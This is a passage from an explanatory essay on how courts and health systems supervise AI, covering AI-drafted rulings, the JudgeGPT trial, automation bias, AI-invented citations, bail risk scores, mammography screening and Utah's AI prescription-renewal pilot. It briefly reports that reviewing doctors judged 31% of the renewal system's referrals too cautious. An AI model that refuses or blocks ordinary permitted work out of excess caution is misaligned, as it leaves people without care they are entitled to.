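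If judges disclosed their use of AI in every order, losing parties might appeal over minor uses, such as correcting punctuation, and judges might avoid useful tools to prevent such appeals. Keeping a private log instead would avoid some of these problems. In most cases nobody would need to read it, but a higher court could open it if a party had good grounds to think the judge had signed a draft without reading it.

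### Whether an AI draft differs from a clerk's

In many American courts, a law clerk already reads the file, discusses it with the judge and drafts an opinion, which the judge edits and issues. A rule against AI drafts therefore needs a reason that doesn't also rule out clerks' drafts. The objection that nobody appointed the AI system to decide cases applies to clerks too.

A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it evaluates the AI tool Learned Hand by the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards are reasonable for evaluating a draft, but they don't cover how the judge and the drafter work together, which is where most of the differences between the tool and human staff lie.

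If a clerk leaves out a case, the judge can ask why and learn what the clerk was thinking. A language model's explanation may not show how it reached its draft. This matters more for a finding about which witness to believe than for a missing case, because the judge can look up the case but needs to know how the drafter interpreted the evidence behind the finding.

Clerks can also be held responsible for AI's mistakes. One judge in the survey calls citing hallucinated cases "a terminable offense" for staff, so a clerk under that rule has a strong reason to check AI's work before the judge sees it. If the court replaces the clerk with AI, it saves a salary but loses that check, and the judge becomes the first person to read the draft.

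Another surveyed judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo were fake. The judge didn't know which tool it was, and current ones are probably much better. But judges learn over months what mistakes a particular clerk tends to make, and this is harder with software because it can change overnight. In Quebec, an update to the underlying model changed the assistants' behaviour so much that the court delayed the launch by several weeks and retested all of them.

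The most important difference may be volume. Suppose a judge has 12 hours a week to review drafts, and her two clerks each write three drafts a week. She can spend two hours on each draft. If AI raises the number to 30 and her hours stay the same, she has 24 minutes for each. Because clerks write slowly, judges have always had time to review each draft, though no one planned it that way. A court that adopts AI drafting would have to protect that time deliberately.

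Some objections to AI drafts also apply to clerks' drafts. One surveyed judge already worries about glossing over "some nuance" when editing employees' work, and thinks AI multiplies the risk. If a judge discovers that a decision doesn't hold up by writing the reasons for it, having a clerk or an AI write them removes that test. The comparison with clerks may therefore give judges more reason to worry about clerks' drafts than to relax about AI's.

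It also assumes that the judge has a clerk. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that Pakistani trial judges have no support staff, so without an AI draft they have to write everything themselves while facing a long backlog of cases.

These differences justify treating some AI-drafted reasons differently from others, but they don't seem to justify a total ban. If the order is routine and the judge has recorded her decision and main reasons, an AI draft adds little risk beyond errors she can catch by comparing it with her note. If the case depends on credibility or unsettled law, she may not know her reasons until she has tried to write them, so Quebec's rule seems much more sensible there.

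### Time saved and cases closed

Most claims that AI saves courts time are predictions rather than measured results. In May 2026 the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that AI would speed up judicial work and make justice cheaper, according to Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026).

The best measurement so far comes from a randomised trial that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran with Pakistan's judiciary and describe in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT and divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group got the assistant and training designed for it, the second got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training.

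JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistani judges, combined OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with a searchable collection of nearly 130,000 documents, almost all of them Pakistani judgments. Only about a quarter of the judges had used a language model before. According to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), the assistant and suitable training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

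Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied users, and the trial covered roughly half of the country's trial judges. The result reflects the combined effect of the assistant and its training, so a court that only bought the software might gain less. Judges who got the tailored training were also more likely to adopt the tool. The quality finding is harder to interpret because Ash and Mehmood planned to measure quality from the written rulings, and a judge who believed the wrong witness can still write a good ruling.

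Closing 6.3% more cases would take a long time to clear a backlog. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024, about 1.85 million of them in trial courts. Suppose a court has 100,000 cases waiting and both receives and closes 100,000 a year. If AI helps it close 6.3% more, the backlog shrinks by 6,300 cases a year and disappears in about 16 years. That is still worth having if the tool is cheap. The Decoder reports a return of $38.50 for every dollar spent, though any such figure depends on how much one values getting a ruling sooner. Newer models might also do more than GPT-4 could.

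Quebec's pilot offers weaker evidence. After two months, 29% of the 17 judges who responded reported significant time savings and 47% reported moderate ones. But they were volunteers, nobody timed their work, and the court dropped its plan for a control group. 65% also felt their workload had stayed the same. They may have spent the time they saved on other cases or on checking, or overestimated how much they saved.

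Careful supervision also limits how much time a judge can save. Suppose the builder's motion would take 150 minutes without AI: 80 to read the papers, 30 to organise notes and 40 to write the order. With AI, the judge still reads for 80 minutes, then spends 15 checking the table and 20 correcting the draft. She saves 35 minutes, or 23%. If she skipped the reading, she would save 115 minutes, or 77%. A court that promises savings that large probably expects its judges to read less.

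AI can also give judges more to read. Several of the surveyed federal judges complained that people without lawyers now use it to produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, and one said that this multiplied the work in those cases. Justice Joseph Kenkel of the Ontario Court of Justice has instead found that people who represent themselves understand the issues and argue "much, much better" with AI's help. If AI does add to judges' work, a 6.3% increase per case would cancel the whole gain measured in Pakistan.

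## When human supervision fails to catch errors

Requiring a human to make the ruling prevents mistakes only if judges notice when the AI system is wrong, and decades of experiments suggest that people are often bad at this. A judge can also comply with the rule by signing an AI draft without opening the case file. This saves much more time than reading everything first, and the losing party usually can't tell whether the judge read the file.

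### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them for. It argues that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it.

Suppose an AI system drafts an order making the homeowner pay the builder's whole $40,000 bill, and its summary of the file omits a dated photograph of the leaking roof. To catch the mistake, the judge needs:

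- the competence to know that defective work can excuse non-payment
- enough time to open the file
- information that didn't come from the AI system, such as the parties' own documents
- the authority to reject the draft without, say, missing a target for closed cases
- a reason to look, such as a belief that the draft may well be wrong or that someone will notice if she misses something

Reviewers need expertise, time and access to the original evidence to catch an AI's errors, and having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another. An expert with a free afternoon still can't find a photograph that the AI left out of its summary if the court gives her only the summary.

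Courts also need to decide what they expect supervision to achieve. In the least demanding version that Gaube and colleagues describe, a person takes over when the system breaks down. A more demanding version requires the person to detect and override wrong outputs. The hardest to achieve is what they call synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so that the two together may do better than either alone.

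Requiring judges to verify AI output works only if they can detect errors, but courts seldom test whether they can. The Superior Court of Québec required the judges in its pilot of AI assistants to verify everything the assistants told them. In the final survey, 89% of respondents called the assistants' limitations understandable and manageable. The court also logged the judges' use of the assistants and separately graded the assistants' answers, but it did not measure whether the judges caught the wrong answers, so it could not tell whether their confidence was justified.

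### Why people stop looking

Automation bias can affect people even when the correct information is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce a problem that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. A judge who relies on an AI summary could easily make the same mistake if the summary omits a letter that is in the case file.

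Experts trained to use AI can still miss its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. All had taken a course on using AI, and they were free to ignore the advice. Doctors who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice.

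A draft can also influence a judge who does read the file. *Anchoring* is the pull that a first number or answer has on later judgments, even if it carries no information. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one. An AI draft is a much more sensible starting point than dice, which makes it harder to disregard. A judge who would have awarded the builder $20,000 might award $30,000 after reading a draft that proposes $40,000, and think the figure was entirely her own.

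Attention also fades when there is little to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a legal draft is a different task, but a judge who has found nothing wrong in the last 80 drafts has a similar reason to expect no errors in the next one.

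### Rulings that went wrong

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the orders, including misquoted state law, references to people who didn't appear in the case, and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

One was an opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that this broke the law school's rule and his own, which he had only given verbally. His chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, but this early draft went onto the public docket without them. It stayed there for three weeks, until a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the judge about misstated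 case outcomes and invented quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

The other was a temporary restraining order that Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued in a case brought by a teachers' union and others. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. Again, an early draft reached the docket without the usual reviews, and the defendants found the errors. Wingate replaced the order three days later and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

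According to both judges, the review never took place, so the incidents are poor evidence of automation bias. They show that a chambers can have a sensible review procedure and still issue an order that hasn't been through it. A filing system that blocked any order without a named reviewer's approval might have stopped both orders.

Neals has since written down his ban on AI, which removes doubt about the rule but wouldn't stop an intern determined to ignore it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and has staff attach Westlaw printouts of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case but not a quotation that a defendant never said or a person unconnected to the lawsuit, so the second clerk also needs to compare the draft with the record.

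Less is known about a judgment of more than C$120 million in a fraud case at the Superior Court of Quebec. The defendants are appealing and allege that it cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, although Lee states it as fact. If the decisions don't exist, nobody looked them up before the court released the judgment, whether or not the judge used AI. Lee points out that Quebec's judges have no duty to disclose their use of AI, so in practice the parties' lawyers have to check the citations. A party without a lawyer may not know how to check them.

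In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had cited decisions that don't exist. He had dismissed a residential care provider's claim, estimated at C$1,225,000, because it came too late. He may have been right about the deadline. But the nonexistent decisions were central to his reasoning, according to Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*.

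The arbitrator's own checking did not catch the errors, and the award could not be appealed. Sheehan (2026), annulling the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, explained that the care provider and its association had to show a defect in the process. According to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026), the annulment came more than eight months after the award, and the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

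A US appeals court hinted at another failure in February 2026, apparently without grounds. Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, reversed a ruling by Judge Xavier Rodriguez on a Texas election law and added a footnote about his Wall Street Journal interview on using AI in a Texas election case. She conceded that it was "uncertain" whether this was the same case, but warned that the public must not think federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

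The newspaper had described an experiment that Rodriguez ran after deciding the case. According to the passage quoted in Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, a commentary for an AI security company, Rodriguez and his clerks spent ten months on the evidence and issued a 140-page opinion. He then ran the same evidence through an AI tool out of curiosity, and within minutes it produced a draft that still needed fact-checking. Legaltech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) also concludes that the article shows responsible use.

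AI had no part in the ruling in that case, so no check on AI failed. If anything failed, it was the appeals court's check of its own source. The footnote could still do harm, because judges who see a colleague criticised for talking openly about AI may keep quiet about their own use.

Judges also have to catch invented cases in what the parties file. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, counts 284 Canadian judgments that note faulty use of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia now asks for the full text of decisions as well as their names, since a party can't easily produce a case that doesn't exist. This helps only if the text comes from an official source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers had to produce the decisions they had cited and submitted text that ChatGPT had made up.

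### Judges and risk scores

A judge cannot check a risk score the way a clerk checks a citation, because nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next month. Researchers therefore have to study how judges use scores across many cases.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how showing judges a score affected their bail decisions. Staff calculated the score from each arrested person's age and criminal history, and the judge saw it only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the score had little overall effect on these decisions.

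In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the score had made those decisions more accurate. Random assignment lets researchers answer this without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge imposes cash bail on 250, and 120 of the others are later rearrested. With it, she imposes cash bail on 300, and 100 of the others are rearrested. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without cash bail. The score has therefore led the judge to impose cash bail on 20 more of these people, and on 30 more people who didn't need it.

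In the 1,891 real cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when the judge was given the score. Replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions worse, partly because the score recommended cash bail too often for non-white defendants. Llama 3, a 2024 language model far behind current ones, also did worse than the judge. The judge was apparently right to give the score little weight. In the New York bail research, by contrast, a statistical model predicted flight better than judges did. Whether a judge should defer to a score depends on the score, and an individual judge has no good way to tell whether a particular one deserves deference.

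From 2011, Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their bail decisions more after the law took effect, so racial disparities grew. Letting judges overrule a risk score can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it.

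In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that the official tool had advised release. This protection could be good if fear of bad publicity had been making judges too harsh, but it also gives them less reason to look for the tool's mistakes.

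The influence may not last. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges drifted back toward their old habits within a few years. A court that measures how judges use an AI tool in the first six months could misjudge how they will use it later.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people alone, by 0.64. A judge with AI may therefore do worse than one of them would alone, even though each can correct the other's mistakes.

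The results depended on whether people or the AI system were more accurate alone. Adding the AI system improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 when the system was more accurate. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when the system is wrong, while people who are worse at it reject too many correct answers. Combinations of people and AI also tended to lose accuracy when choosing between options and did better at creating things such as text, although few of the experiments covered creative tasks.

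A court shouldn't apply these averages directly, because the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, many of the participants had no special expertise, and accuracy isn't the only reason to keep a judge. But the pattern casts doubt on the idea that supervision will become safer as AI improves, since a judge adds most to a system that performs worse than she does, and courts will want to buy systems that outperform judges.

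Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks policymakers have relied on supervision without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, requiring a human reviewer can make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because any failure then looks like the reviewer's fault. This is the moral crumple zone problem at the scale of a whole policy. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that people can supervise it.

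That is a demanding standard, and nobody applies it to unaided judges, whose accuracy courts rarely measure either. But it could be met, for example by including some planted errors in a trial like the one of JudgeGPT in Pakistan.

### A thousand drafts

Suppose a court's AI system writes 1,000 draft rulings, and a judge reviews each one. The first row of the table describes an early system that makes mistakes fairly often. The second describes a better system whose reviewers have grown used to finding no mistakes. In the third, an update has made the better system as unreliable as the early one, but the reviewers haven't noticed. The catch rates are invented.

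| System | Drafts with errors | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 (5%) | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Better | 10 (1%) | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Better, after a bad update | 50 (5%) | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The better system is safer for litigants even though the supervision is much worse, because 8 wrong rulings get through instead of 20. Nearly all of the improvement came from the software, so a court that judged its reviewers only by the number of wrong rulings would wrongly conclude that they were doing well.

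Review also catches fewer errors per hour as the system improves. If each draft takes half an hour, the judges need 500 hours to review them all. That is about 17 hours for each error they catch with the early system and 250 with the better one. They may also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they wrongly change just 0.5% of the better system's 990 correct drafts, they add about 5 errors while removing 2.

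The fall from 60% to 20% in the share of errors caught is larger than experiments would predict. When people searched cluttered images for tools, they found 93% of the tools when they were common and 70% when they were rare. A proportional drop would take the judges from 60% to about 45%, so they would catch only 4 or 5 of the better system's 10 errors in 500 hours and miss 5 or 6.

Whether catching two errors justifies 500 hours of review depends on the stakes. A court could reasonably stop reading every draft in minor disputes but continue to do so for criminal sentences.

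One remaining purpose of supervision is to notice when the system changes. Individual judges may be bad at this. In the last row of the table, 40 wrong rulings get through, twice as many as with the early system. Each judge sees only a few of the mistakes and may take them for bad luck. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight in which someone monitors results across many cases. That person could spot a sudden rise in one kind of ruling without reading any file closely.

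Error counts also don't measure what a judge contributes when she decides which parent a child should live with and explains the decision to the other parent. But she can't do either properly if she has only skimmed the draft, so this work also requires her time.

A court could keep that time by reviewing fewer drafts more thoroughly. Suppose 8 of the better system's 10 errors are in the 100 most difficult cases. If judges reviewed only those cases, they could spend the same 500 hours on them, or five hours each. An error would appear in 8% of the drafts they read, which should help them stay alert. The two errors in the other 900 cases would go unnoticed unless someone appealed. The plan also depends on identifying the difficult cases in advance, and a case can look routine because the AI system left out the fact that makes it difficult.

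### Losing the skill to check

Supervisors may also get worse at catching errors because they stop doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual happens, which requires the skills they no longer practise.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

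These were experienced doctors, and a drop of 6 percentage points in a few months is worrying. But the researchers didn't assign AI at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but only weak evidence of how large it would be.

Nobody has a comparable measure for judges, because a court can't count the arguments a judge failed to notice. Any loss of skill would most likely appear in how judges write the reasons for their decisions. After five years of editing AI drafts, a judge may be slower to see that an argument doesn't work, and one who has never written without AI drafts may not learn to see it. Masuhara has raised the wider concern that AI could be "de-skilling" legal professionals.

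A court could help its judges stay in practice by having them decide some cases, say one in ten, entirely without AI. These rulings would give the court a baseline to compare with assisted ones. If it chose the cases at random, it could also find out whether the judges' skills were fading, though it would need a panel of other judges to assess the rulings.

### What improves weak review

The remedy with the most direct support is for judges to decide before they see the AI system's answer. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they received it before making their own decision than afterwards. The participants weren't judges, but the order of the steps is easy to change, and deciding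 first protects against anchoring in particular.

People may resist having to decide before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but people tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A court that chose its software based on judges' preferences could therefore end up with the least safe version. Deciding first also takes longer, and it can't help a judge whose only source is the AI system's summary.

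Planting errors for reviewers to find can help counter fading attention. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and record whether the operator spots it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that brief practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. A court could similarly add a false citation to some drafts, or leave a document out of others, and record whether the reviewer notices.

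Almost no court knows how well its judges check for errors. Planting errors, which no court appears to have tried, would also let a court measure this. If judges caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the court could estimate a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin would fall to about 10 points. A planted error that nobody caught could end up in a real order, so the court would have to remove every one before issuing the ruling, or use closed cases, where judges might guess that they were being tested.

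Random audits sound more familiar to courts, but the best evidence on them is discouraging. For nearly 15 years, staff lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions and sent judges a memo about any legal error before the decision went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won. It attributes this to the Board's performance target, because reporting a high accuracy rate conflicted with finding more errors.

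An audit can also miss errors by chance. If 8 wrong rulings remain among 1,000 and an auditor re-examines 50 at random, the sample has about a two in three chance of containing none of them. The court might then conclude that all its rulings were correct. Audits work better when the change to be detected is large, such as the bad update in the table, or when several courts that use the same system pool their results. The auditor should also work for someone who doesn't benefit from a low error count.

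Limits on caseload would give judges the time that every other remedy requires. No experiment has tested these limits on judges reviewing AI drafts, but there is good evidence of what happens when reviewing judges get busier. After 2002, a surge of immigration cases reached two US federal appeals courts. The law professor Bert Huang found in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) that these courts then overturned trial judges less often in ordinary civil cases unrelated to immigration. This was presumably because the appeals judges had less time to find reasons to disagree, not because they had decided to trust the trial courts more. A judge with a stack of competent-looking AI drafts would be in much the same position.

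A court could limit how many AI drafts each judge reviews per week, based on how long a careful review takes in a sample of cases. But courts often buy AI to close more cases, and a strict limit would reduce that gain. A chief judge with a backlog will be tempted to raise the limit whenever the drafts seem good, but that is also when reviewers are least likely to notice errors.

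## Doctors, pilots and lawyers compared with judges

The IMF economists expect people in several other professions to keep supervising AI. They think a society probably won't hand over flying an airliner or diagnosing disease completely, because mistakes can be so grave, and they give surgeons some of the highest shielding scores. But the four professions below differ in most of the other factors that might justify supervision. The entries are generalisations, mainly about the United States and Europe.

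| | Judges | Doctors | Airline pilots | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Liberty, custody of children, money | Injury or death, usually of one patient | Hundreds of deaths at once, including the pilot's | The client's case, money or liberty |
| Do outcomes reveal the right answer? | Rarely | Often, sometimes after years | Usually, and quickly | For citations, yes; for strategy, seldom |
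| Who is liable? | Almost never the judge; sometimes the state | The doctor, the hospital and their insurers | The airline | The lawyer and an insurer |
| Can the affected person consent? | The losing side usually can't refuse | Usually | Passengers can only decide whether to fly | The client can; the opponent can't |
| Are reasons owed? | Usually, to the parties and higher courts | The patient is owed an explanation before treatment | Not to passengers | To the client, and to the court for what they file |

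Judges look unusual in several rows of the table. A patient can refuse a treatment and a client can sack a lawyer, but the homeowner in the leaking-roof dispute can't refuse to be sued. AI arbitration avoids this problem only because both sides agree to it. Judges also have to give reasons for their decisions in a way that pilots don't, because passengers who land safely have received what they paid for even if nobody explains why the captain changed altitude.

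The professions also differ in who can change the rules. Judges largely run their own courts, and constitutions often protect their role. Doctors depend on licensing laws, which a government can waive, as Utah did for an AI system in 2026.

### Reading mammograms with AI

The best evidence that AI can safely reduce human checking in medicine comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to double reading or to reading with AI. The AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones.

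In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That is about one more cancer found for every 700 women screened.

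The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Double reading of 1,000 scans takes 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. That is enough to read every woman's scan once and about 12 in every 100 a second time.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The later follow-up therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers designed the trial to rule out a substantial increase, and it did. The share of all cancers that screening caught was also 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

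Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and cancers that appeared later revealed many of the mistakes, so no panel of experts had to agree on what each scan showed.

But a person read every scan in MASAI. The trial tested whether one reader with AI could replace two without it, so it isn't evidence for removing the radiologist. It also used one AI product in one part of Sweden, and it couldn't show whether radiologists would lose skill after years of working this way.

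### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah is testing something much closer to unsupervised AI. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions there. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but not to start a new medicine or change a dose. The 191 drugs it can renew include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

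A renewal works roughly like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.
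5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals every month. In this third phase, a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone reviews the decision, and most decisions may never be reviewed.

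In the first five months, the system approved 72% of requests and referred the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the approvals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the approvals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the system would approve 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and the second would also not accept about 22 of those 65. It is generous to count a renewal as appropriate when either doctor accepts it, though doctors also disagree with one another. The reviewers worked for Doctronic,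 and the state has since started an independent review.

These figures measure agreement with doctors, not patient outcomes. Researchers could follow patients to see how many had a serious bleed or stopped taking their medicine, much as MASAI counted later cancers. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, with most outcome measures scheduled for later phases.

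The early phases are also too small to rule out rare harm. Suppose the system seriously harmed one patient in every 2,000 renewals. If each of the first 1,250 patients had one renewal, the chance that none of them was seriously harmed would be about 54%. At that rate, a programme that handled 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm about 50 people annually.

Doctors have objected from the start. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the government in April 2026, and the board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice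 that a condition is getting worse.

The chance is real only if the doctor takes it, and Doctronic's proposal notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the information behind ordinary renewals when it considers whether the AI system should need access to patients' existing medical records. That comparison is right for a patient whose doctor's office would have approved the refill in ten seconds, but poor for one whose doctor would have ordered a blood test.

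The state has changed some of the terms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists outside validation of the data, better use of medical records and the removal of one drug. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group. A second pilot has a stricter test. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time, and later more than 99%, before the state eases review. Doctronic's early results would not have met that standard under either method of counting.

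About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company plans to check only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement calls for doctors to review all of them. The difference matters because, starting in the second phase, patients would get medicine before a doctor had seen the request.

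In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and announced three more pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI system issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 more while a doctor reviews its decisions daily, and after that a doctor reviews a weekly sample. It can choose only from treatments the programme has approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Reviewing a prescription a day late seems reasonable here, because one day's use of an acne cream is unlikely to do much harm.

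Utah's experience therefore only partly supports the IMF forecast. The state government has agreed in principle to let AI prescribe without a doctor deciding each case, but it started with narrow tasks and, for Doctronic, had kept the doctor in place longer than the company may have hoped. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, had warned of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to approval of others. Utah's move from refills to first prescriptions within a year fits that description, though an acne cream is safer than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

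The main argument for going beyond supervised use is a shortage of doctors. Cazzaniga and colleagues made this argument for poor countries, and Doctronic makes it in a rich one, with a proposal that cites shortages of primary care doctors in all but five of Utah's counties. A patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets may be better off with an imperfect system, but someone who could easily have seen a doctor takes on the same risk only for convenience.

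### Who pays for a medical mistake

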